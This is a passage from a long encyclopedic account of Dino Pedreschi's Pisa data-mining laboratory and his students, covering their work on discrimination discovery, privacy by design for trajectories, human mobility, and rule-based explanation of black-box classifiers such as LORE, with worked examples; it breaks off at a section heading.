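# Dino Pedreschi's students and the Pisa school of explainable and ethical AI

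## The laboratory and the people trained there, 1987–2026

Dino Pedreschi (born 1958) is an Italian computer scientist and a full professor at the University of Pisa. He built the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab) with Fosca Giannotti, who spent most of her career at Italy's National Research Council (CNR). The university runs the lab with ISTI, the CNR's institute of information science in Pisa. The Scuola Normale Superiore, a small university in the same city, has since joined them. The lab's members began by looking for patterns in databases, and over three decades they moved on to discrimination, privacy, human movement, the explanation of automated decisions and, lately, the effects of AI on its users. Five younger researchers did much of that work: Anna Monreale, Luca Pappalardo, Riccardo Guidotti, Cecilia Panigutti and Salvatore Rinzivillo.

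Data mining is the use of algorithms to find patterns in large collections of data. ISTI-CNR, in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining (KDD)*, counts classification, clustering (the grouping of similar records) and pattern discovery among the field's mature tools. Classification matters most for what follows. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and applicants who will not. An algorithm derives the classifier's rules from training data, a set of past cases with known outcomes, and the classifier then applies them to new cases. If loan officers once turned down a group of people unfairly, a classifier trained on their decisions can go on doing so.

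Many classifiers are black-box models, whose inner workings are hidden from users or too complex for them to follow. Giannotti illustrates the problem with a story in a project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds. A wealthy friend of hers applied for a credit card and got a very low limit, which the bank teller could not explain. He asked the bank's executives and learned that an algorithm had lowered his score. After a long investigation, the reason turned out to be the bad credit of his house's previous owner. The story includes no bank name or date, so it is better read as an illustration than as a documented case, but it shows the purpose of explainable AI (XAI), a set of methods that give people understandable reasons for an AI system's outputs. Some of these methods add an explaining module to a finished black box, while others replace the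 black box with a model that people can read directly.

### Pedreschi, Giannotti and the founding of the lab

Pedreschi graduated from the University of Pisa in 1982 and received his doctorate there in 1987. He joined the staff in 1988 and became associate professor in 1992 and full professor in 2000, according to the university's *Dino Pedreschi*. He worked on other subjects before data mining. The KDD Lab's *Pedreschi Dino* lists topics including logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules from which the computer derives conclusions, and deductive databases, which apply such rules to stored records.

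Giannotti also graduated in computer science at Pisa in 1982, and her career and Pedreschi's overlapped unusually closely from then on. Both spent 1989–90 in Austin, he at the University of Texas and she at MCC, an electronics and computing corporation. Both visited CWI in Amsterdam in 1993 and UCLA in 1995, and both spent 2009–10 at Albert-László Barabási's centre for network research in Boston, according to the KDD Lab's *Giannotti Fosca* and Pedreschi's own page. This overlap makes it hard to credit either of them alone with the lab's direction.

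The KDD Lab was probably founded in 1994, the year the lab itself gives on Giannotti's page. Falling Walls, in *Fosca Giannotti*, gives the same year in almost the same words, so the two should count as one source. The Scuola Normale Superiore, in *Fosca Giannotti*, says she has co-led the lab since 1996, but this dates only her role. The two dates can both be right if the group existed for two years before its joint leadership took shape.

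A third date, July 1999, sometimes causes confusion. That month Pedreschi (1999), in *new web site*, a notice in the data mining newsletter KDnuggets, announced the lab's web pages and described a group already at work, with members from the university's computer science department and from CNUCE, then a CNR institute. The group planned a data mining environment built on a logic database language, so that the same system could process patterns mined from data and rules supplied by experts. The design clearly reflects Pedreschi's earlier field. He also wanted to turn mined knowledge into "higher-level rules" that end users could apply. The users he had in mind were businesses, not people subject to automated decisions, so it would go too far to treat this plan as the origin of the rule-based explanations that the lab produced from 2018.

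### Supervisors and students

Four of the five researchers wrote their theses under Pedreschi, three of them with Giannotti as the other supervisor. In *Privacy by Design in Data Mining* (2011), Monreale set out to build privacy guarantees into an analysis from the start. Pappalardo followed in December 2014 with a thesis on human movement, social networks and economic development. In *Personal Data Analytics* (2017), Guidotti designed algorithms that find patterns in a person's purchases, journeys or music for that person's own benefit. Panigutti wrote *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications* (2022) under Pedreschi and the lawyer Giovanni Comandè of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, and took her degree from the Scuola Normale Superiore rather than the University of Pisa. The title page names Comandè, but the Scuola Normale's catalogue lists only Pedreschi, as external supervisor.

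| Researcher | Thesis subject | Supervisors | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Monreale, 2011 | Privacy by design in data mining | Pedreschi and Giannotti | Associate professor, University of Pisa |
| Luca Pappalardo, 2014 | Human movement, social networks and economic development | Pedreschi and Giannotti | Senior researcher, CNR; associate professor, Scuola Normale Superiore |
| Riccardo Guidotti, 2017 | Analysis of personal data for the individual's own use | Pedreschi and Giannotti | Associate professor, University of Pisa |
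| Cecilia Panigutti, 2022 | Explainable AI in healthcare | Pedreschi and Comandè | Joint Research Centre, European Commission (last confirmed in 2024) |

Only the last of these theses is about explainable AI (XAI). Monreale and Guidotti, who later became two of the lab's main authors on the subject, took it up after their doctorates, so Pedreschi and Giannotti did not teach it to them as an established specialism when they were students. This fits the field's own chronology. The project team's final report on Giannotti's European grant, CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, dates the emergence of XAI to 2016.

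Three of the four have stayed in Pisa. The University of Pisa's staff profiles *Anna Monreale* and *Riccardo Guidotti* list both in the computer science department, and Guidotti now leads his own project, MIMOSA (2024–2029), which aims to extract readable and accurate models for use in medicine and finance. Pappalardo divides his time between the CNR and the Scuola Normale, and he still teaches with Pedreschi, his former supervisor. Their *human ai coevolution course* offered ten lessons in April 2026 on how people and AI systems shape each other. Panigutti left Pisa and by 2024 was at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, where she worked on Gomez Gutierrez, Soler Garrido and colleagues' *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT)* (2024), a report on the centre that gives the Commission technical help in supervising very large online platforms.

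Pedreschi has had other students besides these four. Roberto Trasarti wrote *Mastering the Spatio-Temporal Knowledge Discovery Process* (2010) under the same two tutors as Monreale. Cintia wrote *Knowledge Discovery through Mobility Data Integration* (2015) with Mirco Nanni as his tutor and Pedreschi as a supervisor. Nanni now heads the ISTI side of the lab, where Trasarti is a senior researcher.

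The evidence suggests that Rinzivillo is a colleague of Pedreschi's, not a former student. He graduated at Catania in 2001 and entered the Pisa doctorate in 2002, according to the KDD Lab's *Rinzivillo Salvatore*. His first papers on data mining, from 2004 onwards, were with Franco Turini, another Pisa computer scientist. The bibliographic database dblp lists his thesis, Rinzivillo (2005), *Knowledge discovery from spatial transactions*, without a supervisor, and accounts differ on whether he received the degree in 2005 or 2007. Rinzivillo and Turini published a journal article with exactly the same title in 2007, so Turini is the most likely supervisor. In the KDD Lab's list of Rinzivillo's publications, Pedreschi first appears as a co-author in 2008, on a paper about the visual analysis of movement data. Rinzivillo is now a senior researcher at ISTI.

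Students of Pedreschi's students have also begun to graduate, and his part in their training varies. Pellungrini's *Modeling & Predicting Privacy Risk in Personal Data* (2020) continued Monreale's line of work, with Monreale as tutor and Pedreschi also formally a supervisor. Giovanni Mauro wrote *Understanding and Modelling Urban Dynamics* (2025) under Pappalardo, with Angelo Facchini as co-supervisor. Pedreschi had no formal role, though Mauro took his degree in the national doctorate in AI, which Pedreschi coordinated for several years.

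### Grants, programmes and honours

Grants, doctoral places and citations are a fair guide to the lab's size and reach, but not to how it ranks against other European groups in explainable AI.

The best-known grant is Giannotti's €2.5 million over five years for the project "XAI" (number 834756), from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists. The KDD Lab announced it in *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*. The lab's *Science and technology for the eXplanation of AI decision making* gives the planned dates as 30 September 2019 to 30 September 2024, but the final report gives the end date as 30 September 2025, a year later. Giannotti led the project, and Pedreschi was responsible for Pisa's share of it. The University of Pisa names him as principal investigator for "XAI" in its list of ERC projects, but gives its own role as beneficiary, whereas for other projects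 on the list it is the host institution.

CORDIS credits the project with about 150 publications and 14 doctoral theses on XAI. According to the same report, the lab's survey of methods for explaining black-box models has more than 7,000 citations, a very large number for a computer science paper. However, the survey came out in 2018, before the grant began, so it was not a result of the grant. Anybody who needs to introduce the field may also cite a survey, so the figure reflects the use of the lab's overview of XAI more than the use of its algorithms. According to CORDIS, the ERC has since awarded a follow-up grant, from its 2025 call, to turn one of the project's last methods into a tool for biomedical scientists.

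SoBigData is a larger and more collective project, a European research infrastructure that gives scientists shared data and software for studying society. CNR-ISTI coordinates it. Giannotti was its coordinator and later deputy director of its SoBigData++ phase. In 2021 the forum that plans Europe's research infrastructures put SoBigData on its roadmap, and according to CORDIS, SoBigData's members are now preparing to turn it into a European legal entity. *SoBigData.it* (2024), a document from Italy's Ministry of Universities and Research (MUR), sets the budget for the Italian part alone at €19,998,550, of which 41% goes to the south of the country. Little of that sum can count as the KDD Lab's own income.

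Pedreschi's largest responsibilities have been national. FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research) was Italy's main publicly funded AI programme under its post-pandemic recovery plan. The CNR coordinated the programme, which involved 350 researchers and 25 public and private partners and received €114.5 million from the ministry, according to FBK Magazine's *For a Human-Centered AI* (2025). It began in January 2023 and had a 40-month term, according to the University of Catania's *FAIR*. The University of Bologna's *FAIR* lists ten areas, each under a different lead institution. Pisa led the first, on human-centred AI, and Pedreschi coordinated it. Of the ten areas, it was the closest to his lab's earlier work.

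The national doctorate in AI is organised similarly, as five federated courses that together involve 61 universities and research bodies by the University of Pisa's count. Pisa runs the course on AI for society, which opened in 2021/22 with 44 funded places advertised on the Data Science PhD site. The University of Pisa's *National PhD in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists Pedreschi as coordinator and Monreale as his deputy. The university's call for 2024/25, *Corso di dottorato in intelligenza artificiale (dottorato nazionale)* (2024), still names Pedreschi as coordinator. By the call for 2026/27, which offers 37 places, Salvatore Ruggieri had replaced him, while Monreale remains vice-coordinator. Ruggieri is a full professor and a senior member of the KDD Lab, so the post stayed within the group.

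The course awarded its first nine doctorates in February 2025. ANSA, in *All'Università di Pisa proclamati i primi nove dottori in IA* (2025), reported an average intake of 50 students, 17% of them foreign, and more than three times as many applicants. Two of the nine had done their research in Pisa, one at the university and one at ISTI. The others worked in Florence, Trento, Modena, L'Aquila, Trieste and at the Università Cattolica. Pedreschi shaped the programme, but that does not make the nine graduates his students.

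The lab's conference record goes back to 2004, when Pisa hosted the main European meetings on machine learning and data mining, with Pedreschi and Giannotti as co-chairs. The proceedings they edited include Rinzivillo and Turini's *Classification in Geographical Information Systems* (2004). Pedreschi was later vice-chair of the international conferences ICDM in 2005 and ICDE in 2014, and Giannotti was programme chair of ICDM in 2008. In May 2023 the Italian AI community held its Ital-IA meeting in Pisa, and dblp lists Giannotti, Monreale and Rinzivillo among the six editors of its proceedings. According to the KDD Lab's announcement, FAIR's first workshop on human-centred AI also took place in the city.

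Pedreschi's and Giannotti's honours are easier to separate than their work. Pedreschi received a Google Research Award in 2009 for his research on privacy in data mining, and the University of Pisa gave him its Ordine del Cherubino in 2017. The university's Department of Computer Science announced his most recent European appointment, to the group drafting the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content. Giannotti holds the ERC grant. KDnuggets put her on its list of 19 "Inspiring Women" in AI in March 2019, and since February 2020 she has been Italy's delegate to the part of the EU's Horizon Europe research programme that covers digital technology, industry and space.

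## Mining data about people: discrimination, privacy and movement, 2008–2018

In 2008 Pedreschi and two Pisa colleagues, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, argued that although data mining had a reputation for causing discrimination, auditors could also use it to detect discrimination in past decisions. Standard statistics can test a suspicion the auditor already has, such as that a bank treats women unfairly in general. But a bank can treat women fairly on average and still refuse car loans to most older women, and there are far too many such combinations of group and loan type to check by hand.

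### Extended lift

The method searches records of past decisions for classification rules. Each rule links some features of a case to a decision, for example living in New York City to a bad credit rating. The rule's support is the share of all records that have both the features and the decision. Its confidence is the share of records with those features that also have the decision.

To measure discrimination, the auditor compares two rules that differ only in whether they mention a protected group. If A is the group, B the other features (the context) and C the decision, then:

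extended lift = confidence of (A and B → C) ÷ confidence of (B → C)

In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a longer account from 2010, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini give the invented example of a bank that gives a bad rating to 25% of all applicants in New York City, but to 75% of Black applicants there. The extended lift is 75 ÷ 25 = 3. A rule counts as discriminatory if its lift reaches a threshold that the auditor chooses. Where to set the threshold is a legal and political question that mathematics cannot settle.

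The 25% covers everybody in the city, including Black applicants, so extended lift understates the gap between them and everyone else. If Black applicants made up a fifth of the total, the bank would give a bad rating to only 12.5% of the others, and the ratio between the two groups would be 6.

The result also depends on which decision the auditor looks at. Ruggieri and his co-authors tested the method on a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. Among customers who wanted a used car and had no checking account, 96.3% had a good rating and 3.7% had a bad one. For women in this group who were not single, the figures were 84.6% and 15.4%. The lift is 0.88 for good ratings, which looks like a mild disadvantage, but 4.15 for bad ratings. When only two decisions are possible, a stricter version of the test therefore requires both lifts to stay below the threshold.

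These are all examples of direct discrimination, in which the rule mentions the protected group. In indirect discrimination, a rule puts the same burden on the group without mentioning it. The classic case is redlining, the refusal of credit to people from certain neighbourhoods. Suppose the bank does not record race but gives a bad rating to 95% of applicants from one neighbourhood, where 80% of residents are Black according to the census. Out of 100 applicants, 80 are then Black, and only five applicants in total avoid a bad rating. Even if all five are Black, the other 75 Black applicants, or 94% of the 80, have bad ratings. The city's average is 25%, so the lift is at least 3.7.

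Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini therefore concluded in *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008) that deleting race or sex from the data does not guarantee fair treatment. The calculation assumes, however, that the census figure also holds for credit applicants. If mainly white residents apply, the bound does not hold.

The highest lifts in the German data rest on very few people. Among customers with large savings who had been in their jobs for one to four years, those over 52 had a lift of 9 for bad ratings. Only 18 customers had that combination of savings and time in the job, and the two with bad ratings were both over 52. With a minimum support of 0.3%, or three customers, the search also produced 20 million rules that mention a protected group. The same three authors had already added tests of statistical significance in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*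 (2009), but on 20 million rules an ordinary 5% test could flag up to a million by chance. The method is best seen as a way to find cases that deserve investigation.

### From association to cause

A high lift shows that a group fares worse, but not why. In *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015) objected that the field's existing data mining methods relied mainly on correlation, although people who sue for discrimination have to show a causal connection between their protected characteristic and the outcome.

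The best-known illustration is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men had a clearly higher admission rate than women. But women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and a department-by-department comparison showed a small bias in favour of women. Department was a confounding variable, related to both the applicant's sex and the admission decision. An auditor who included the department in the context would see this, but a rule search would also return the misleading rule for the whole university.

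Pedreschi, Ruggieri and three researchers in Pakistan answered the objection in *Causal inference for social discrimination reasoning* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2020). Their method starts with one person, such as a woman whom a lender has refused, and finds the 15 most similar cases. In their example, the lender refused four of the seven women in this group and three of the eight men. The refusal rates are 57.1% and 37.5%, a difference of 19.6 percentage points.

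The men may still differ from the women in ways that affect the decision, for instance in hours worked. The method therefore gives each man a propensity score, e, the probability that somebody with his characteristics is a woman, and counts him e ÷ (1 − e) times. A man with a score of 0.5 counts once, and a man with a score of 0.8 counts four times. If the five successful men all have scores of 0.8 and the three refused men have scores of 0.5, the men's weighted refusal rate is 3 ÷ 23, or 13%, and the difference grows to 0.441. This suggests discrimination, because men who closely resemble the women are getting loans that the women are not. If the five successful men instead have scores of 0, they drop out of the comparison, and the same 15 decisions give a difference of −0.429, which suggests favouritism towards the women.

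Qureshi and colleagues tried this on two public datasets, with an income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome and women as the protected group. The unadjusted difference overstated both discrimination and favouritism almost everywhere. After adjustment, the gap was still 35.6 percentage points in the worst-affected group of women. Nobody decides a person's income the way a bank decides on a loan, so these figures test the method but are not evidence against any particular decision-maker.

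Unlike several rival methods, this one does not need an expert to draw a diagram of causes, but it can only adjust for variables in the data. It also covers only direct discrimination. If employers keep women out of well-paid occupations, adjusting for occupation removes part of the harm from the result. Legal scholars dispute whether race can count as a "treatment", like a drug in a medical trial. The 2020 paper therefore answers the Berkeley objection only when the confounding variable is in the data.

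### Privacy by design for trajectories

Ruggieri and his co-authors noticed that inferring race from a neighbourhood resembles a privacy attack in which someone combines an anonymised dataset with outside knowledge to identify the people in it. Monreale worked on defences against such attacks. Her approach, privacy by design, took its name from a principle that Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's privacy commissioner, developed in the 1990s. No known method protects every kind of personal data while keeping it useful for every kind of analysis, so Monreale first specified the data, the attacker's knowledge and the intended analysis, and then looked for a method that worked for that combination.

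*Movement Data Anonymity through Generalization* (Monreale, Andrienko and colleagues, 2010) applied this approach to trajectories, the time-ordered records of places that people or vehicles have visited. Andrienko and two co-authors worked at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. Rinzivillo, Pedreschi and Giannotti also co-wrote the paper. *Privacy-by-design in big data analytics and social mining* (Monreale, Rinzivillo and colleagues, 2014) explains the method step by step, using a week of GPS records from private cars in Milan.

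They assume an attacker who knows that a driver's trajectory is in the dataset and has followed her for long enough to learn, for example, that she went to a shopping mall, then a park, then the railway station. Removing her name does little to protect her, because GPS records are so precise that hardly any two trajectories are the same. If only one includes those three stops in that order, the attacker learns everywhere else she went. Any part of a trajectory can identify someone or be what the attacker wants to find out, so the method has to protect all of it.

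The next step replaces exact places with areas. An algorithm picks out the points where cars start, stop or turn significantly, and groups the points that lie close together. It then divides the map into cells by assigning each spot to the nearest group centre. Cells are smaller where there is more activity. Each trajectory becomes a list of the cells that the car crossed, which already makes many trajectories look alike.

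The method then enforces a minimum group size, k. A sequence of cells that appears in fewer than k trajectories is dangerous because it narrows the search to a few people. In the published data, each such sequence must appear in at least k trajectories or not at all. An attacker who knows any part of a trajectory then has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right one. In the 2010 tests on real GPS data, the protection was much stronger than this worst case.

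The last step is to check whether the data are still useful for the intended analysis, which here was finding clusters of cars that follow similar routes, such as those of commuters. Monreale and her co-authors ran the same clustering algorithm before and after the changes, and the ten largest clusters looked very similar. As k rose, members of an original cluster still tended to stay together, but the clusters also took in more cars from outside. This happened because the method makes each trajectory more like its neighbours, so cars with unusual routes join a nearby cluster. A planner could still see from the published data which routes matter most, but might overestimate how many people use them. As noted in the 2014 paper, the data would be no use for a service that depends on one person's movements.

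The same paper applies privacy by design to a company's secrets. A supermarket chain may want an outside firm to find products that customers buy together, without letting the firm learn the results. The chain replaces product names with codes, but a competitor who knows how often each product sells could work out the codes, so the chain also adds fake purchases until each product is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. When the results come back, the chain decodes them and subtracts the fake purchases. In tests on data from Coop, Italy's largest supermarket chain, this method recovered the exact patterns. It can do so because the data's owner keeps a key. Trajectories released to the public remain somewhat distorted, because sharing a key would undo the protection.

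### Measuring the risk, and the link with fairness

Re-identification risk is the probability that someone with given background knowledge can pick out a person's record in a dataset. If k records fit what the attacker knows, the risk is 1/k. Suppose four drivers in a dataset went from the mall to the park. An attacker who knows only that one particular woman made this trip has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing her record. If the attacker learns that she then went to the station, and none of the other three did, the risk rises to 1. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points in space and time can be enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobility dataset.

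PRUDEnce, a system Francesca Pratesi, Monreale and colleagues published in 2018, uses this measure to help an organisation decide what data to share. The organisation prepares several versions of the data with different levels of detail, based on the service the recipient wants to provide. For each version, the system simulates attackers with different amounts of knowledge and records the highest risk each person faces. It also measures how useful the data would be for the service if it included only people below a given level of risk. The organisation can then choose the version with the best balance between risk and usefulness, and alter or remove only the records that are still too risky. If a city traffic map needs only the number of cars on each road, for instance, the organisation has no reason to release trajectories.

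The simulations take a lot of computing. For a person who has visited 30 places and an attacker who knows four of them, there are 27,405 combinations to check, and the system has to repeat this for everybody. In his thesis, Pellungrini used models that predict a person's risk instead of calculating it in full. In the mid-2020s researchers still considered it an open problem to anonymise millions of trajectories by enforcing a minimum group size while keeping the data accurate. Re-identification also remained a risk, and in 2022 Monreale and Pellungrini gave it as a reason for treating mobility data as sensitive.

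Monreale also helped connect privacy with the earlier work on discrimination. In 2015 Sara Hajian, Josep Domingo-Ferrer, Monreale, Pedreschi and Giannotti published a method for releasing private and fair patterns from personal data. They argued that organisations should handle the two risks together, because the patterns can expose the people in the data and lead to unfair decisions about others.

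Protecting privacy can worsen discrimination. Suppose a bank refuses 25 of 100 applicants, including seven of the 20 who belong to a minority. The refusal rate is 35% for the minority and 25% overall, so the ratio between them, called the extended lift, is 1.4. A privacy rule requires each group to have at least ten people, so the bank adds three fictitious applicants to the seven refused from the minority. The data now show 10 refusals out of 23 for the minority and 28 out of 103 overall, and the lift rises to 1.6. If the threshold for discrimination is 1.5, the privacy fix has turned an acceptable pattern into a discriminatory one. Hajian and her co-authors therefore corrected the patterns for privacy and discrimination together. They tried both minimum group sizes and differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results, and found that minimum group sizes gave a better balance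 between protection and usefulness.

### Returners and explorers

Pappalardo used the same kinds of data, phone records and GPS traces, to study how people move. Earlier research had found that the distances people typically travel vary enormously, yet most people's movements are highly predictable. In 2015 Pappalardo, Filippo Simini and colleagues, among them Rinzivillo, Pedreschi, Giannotti and Barabási, offered an explanation in *Nature Communications* by dividing people into "returners", whose range depends mostly on a few places they visit repeatedly, and "explorers", whose range depends on many other places.

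This division is based on the radius of gyration, which measures how widely a person's visits spread over the map. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each visit and the average position of all the visits, so places count for more if they are visited often or lie far from that position. Pappalardo and his co-authors then calculated the same radius for only the k places that a person visits most. (This k is unrelated to Monreale's group size.) Someone whose radius for those k places is more than half of their full radius is a returner, and anyone else is an explorer.

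A woman who divides her visits equally between her home and an office 40 km away has a full radius of 20 km. Her radius for those two places alone is also 20 km, so with k = 2 she is a returner, despite her long commute. Her neighbour makes 45 visits to his home, 45 to an office 4 km away and ten to a town 100 km away in the same direction. His full radius is about 29 km, but his radius for home and office alone is 2 km, so he is an explorer. If k is 3, the town counts among his main places, and he becomes a returner too. The labels describe a person's movements at a chosen k and should not be read as personality types.

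The two groups appeared in both the mobile phone data and the GPS data from cars, which makes them less likely to be an artifact of one recording method. Existing mathematical models of movement did not produce the two groups, so the researchers built one that did. They also found that returners and explorers affect spreading processes such as epidemics differently, since a person who keeps to a few places carries an infection to fewer new ones.

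In *Using Big Data to study the link between human mobility and socio-economic development*, Pappalardo, Pedreschi and colleagues used the radius of gyration to study whether movement can show how prosperous a place is. They had records of 200 million calls made over 45 days in 2007 by 20 million customers of Orange, the French phone company, and kept the 6 million customers who made more than one call every two days. They treated the phone tower that handled most of a person's calls at night as that person's home. The radii varied widely, as they had in earlier phone and GPS studies.

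The researchers also measured the diversity of each person's trips with entropy, which is high when trips are spread evenly over many routes. On their scale, someone who makes 100 trips back and forth between two places scores 0.15, and someone who never repeats a trip scores 1. They averaged both measures for each municipality and compared them with official figures on income, education, unemployment and deprivation. Diversity had the strongest correlation with these figures, while the radius correlated with them in the opposite direction. A randomised version of the data showed no correlation, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

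Confounding is a more likely explanation. Towns have more phone towers than villages, so a walk through a town can register as several different trips. Towns also differ from villages in income and education. The study supports using phone data as a cheap early estimate where official statistics are slow or missing. It is not evidence that more varied travel would make a place richer.

The radius and entropy do not show why people travel. In 2014, Rinzivillo, Pappalardo, Pedreschi and others studied this using individual mobility networks, which map one person's movements as points where the person stops and lines for the trips between them. A place's position in the network is a clue to its purpose. Home, for example, usually has many trips in and out and connects to most of the other places. The researchers trained classifiers on such features to infer the purpose of each trip. Because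 a few purposes account for most trips, they used a chain of classifiers so that the common purposes would not obscure the rare ones. This method was more accurate than earlier ones based on probabilities. Attackers can also use movement data to learn about people. Monreale and colleagues noted in the same year that it is very easy to guess from the raw trajectories in the Milan data where most drivers live and work.

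## Explaining black-box decisions, 2018–2026

The discrimination research could show that a group fared badly, but not why an algorithm had refused a particular applicant. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) saw the two problems as related. They argued that simple rules had worked well for exposing discrimination but were unlikely to be enough to explain a neural network.

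Explaining automated decisions became urgent when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply on 25 May 2018. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. Legal scholars disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to have an individual decision explained. Pedreschi and his co-authors worried that if nobody could produce such explanations, the right would in practice either have no effect or outlaw many systems.

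They also collected cases of algorithms going wrong. In a study of 500,000 records, 29% of consumers had credit scores that differed by at least 50 points between three major US credit bureaus. In another case, researchers deliberately trained an image classifier badly, so that it recognised wolves by the snow behind them, to test whether an explanation would reveal the fault. At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, a screening program of the 1970s and 1980s marked down women and ethnic minorities, whom it identified from surnames and places of birth. That program did not use machine learning, so the problem is not limited to opaque models.

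### Four explanation problems

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, sorted the existing methods by the problem they solve. For a bank that decides on loans with a neural network, the four problems look like this:

| Problem | What someone wants to know | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | How does the network treat all applicants? | A readable model that imitates the whole network |
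| Outcome explanation | Why did it refuse this applicant? | A rule or a list of reasons for one case |
| Inspection | How does its output change as income rises? | A chart |
| Transparent box design | Can the bank do without the network? | A readable model trained on the original data |

Researchers generally accept decision trees, if-then rules and linear models as readable. A decision tree applies a series of tests to each case, such as whether an applicant is over 25, until it reaches a decision. A readable model that imitates a black box is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree. Fidelity differs from accuracy. If a bank's network wrongly refuses 20 good customers and the surrogate refuses the same 20, those errors lower the surrogate's accuracy but not its fidelity.

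Guidotti and his co-authors also found in the survey that researchers mostly judged how understandable a model was by its size, and that nobody had run real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. They found no methods for data other than tables, images and text. In 2021 Guidotti, Pedreschi, Rinzivillo and others followed the survey with *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*.

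### How LORE explains a loan refusal

The group's own method, LORE (local rule-based explanations), explains single decisions. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) assumed that the boundary between approval and refusal may be very complicated overall but is probably simple near any one applicant. Users of LORE need only be able to submit cases to the model and see its decisions, without access to its inner workings.

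Take a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, whom the bank's model has refused. LORE first makes up similar applicants with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution. It starts with many copies of the clerk, swaps values between them and replaces some values at random. It then keeps the best candidates and repeats the process for ten generations. One search looks for similar people whom the model also refuses, and a second looks for similar people whom it approves. In the second search, each candidate's score is:

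score = 1 if the model approves the candidate + (1 − distance from the clerk) − 1 if the candidate is identical to the clerk

The distance runs from 0 to 1. With three features (age, job and income), a different job adds a third. An approved candidate who differs only in job scores 1 + 0.67 = 1.67. An approved clerk whose slightly higher income puts them at a distance of, say, 0.04 scores 1.96. An exact copy of the refused clerk scores 0. The search therefore favours approved applicants just across the boundary, and the first search does the same for refused ones.

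The two searches produce about 1,000 artificial applicants, half refused and half approved. LORE trains a decision tree on them, using the black box's decisions as the correct answers. The clerk's path through the tree gives the reason for the refusal: the applicant is 25 or under, works as a clerk and has an income of 900 or less. LORE also finds counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have to change for a different decision. To do this, it checks every path that ends in approval and counts the conditions that the clerk fails.

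| Path to approval | Conditions the clerk fails |
|---|---|
| 25 or under, clerk, income above 900 | 1 (income) |
| Over 17 and up to 25, another job | 1 (job) |
| Over 25, another job, income up to 1,500 | 2 (age and job) |
| Over 25, income above 1,500 | 2 (age and income) |

LORE reports the paths with the fewest conditions that the clerk doesn't meet. The clerk learns that either an income just above 900 or a different job would have changed the decision.

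Explaining one decision this way takes roughly 10,000 queries to the bank's model. Guidotti and his co-authors had in mind a court case or a company testing its own product, where that many queries are possible. A customer refused by the bank could not run them alone.

### LORE compared with LIME

The best-known alternative was LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. LIME also makes up cases near the one in question, but it generates them at random and fits a linear model to them, which produces a list of weights. In one example from the German credit data, the loan's duration had a weight of 0.11, meaning that a longer duration would have moved the prediction by 0.11 on average. Guidotti and colleagues argued, without having tested it on people, that a single rule is easier to follow and that weights give an applicant only a rough idea of what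 to change.

They tested how well LORE and LIME imitate a black box on three public datasets: 48,842 records of adults' incomes, over 10,000 defendants with risk scores from COMPAS (a US program that predicts reoffending), and the German bank customers from the discrimination research. They trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), a neural network and a support vector machine (another common classifier) on each dataset. LORE's tree agreed with the black box on the case being explained more often than LIME did in six of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier. The gap was widest for the random forest on the COMPAS data, at 94.1% against 82.6%. LIME was better for the neural network on the income data, at 99.8% against 91.8%.

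LORE's fidelity averaged 0.993 out of 1 across all datasets and models, but the researchers measured it on the same artificial cases they had used to train the tree, which inflates any surrogate's score. More worryingly, when they changed a case as LORE's counterfactuals suggested and submitted it to the black box, the decision matched the tree's prediction only 58.8% of the time. An applicant who followed the advice would still have been refused in about two cases in five. The four simpler ways of generating neighbours that they tried did even worse, at 35% to 50%.

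### Explanations that change from run to run

LORE's artificial cases are partly random, so the same applicant can get different reasons on different runs. In the 2018 tests, over ten runs on the same case, the rules for the neural network on the German data had an average overlap of 0.69 in the features they mentioned, where 1 would mean the same features every time. Anchor, a rule-based successor to LIME, scored 0.53.

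In 2024 the group published a stable version of LORE that generates five sets of neighbours, trains a tree on each and merges the five trees into one. On a measure where 0 means identical explanations, variation between runs fell from 0.259 to 0.107. LIME scored 0.159. SHAP, which calculates feature weights using game theory, scored best at 0.017, though its result depends on which reference case the analyst chooses.

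The new version can also avoid advice that people cannot follow. On the COMPAS data, LORE might report that a Black defendant would have had a low risk score if he were white. A judge checking the program for discrimination would want to know that, but the defendant cannot act on it. Users can therefore hold features such as age, race and sex constant, and LORE then changes only the others. It also submits each modified case to the black box and discards it if the decision stays the same, which solves the problem of the failed counterfactuals.

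Greater stability had drawbacks. An explanation took more than five minutes on average. The rules covered more of the artificial neighbours, 74% instead of 49%, but their precision dropped from 99% to 77%, so the black box gave a different decision for almost a quarter of the neighbours that fit the stated reasons. Instability also remains unsolved in the field. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) still cites a growing literature on linear methods that give very different explanations for practically identical cases.

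### From one case to the whole model

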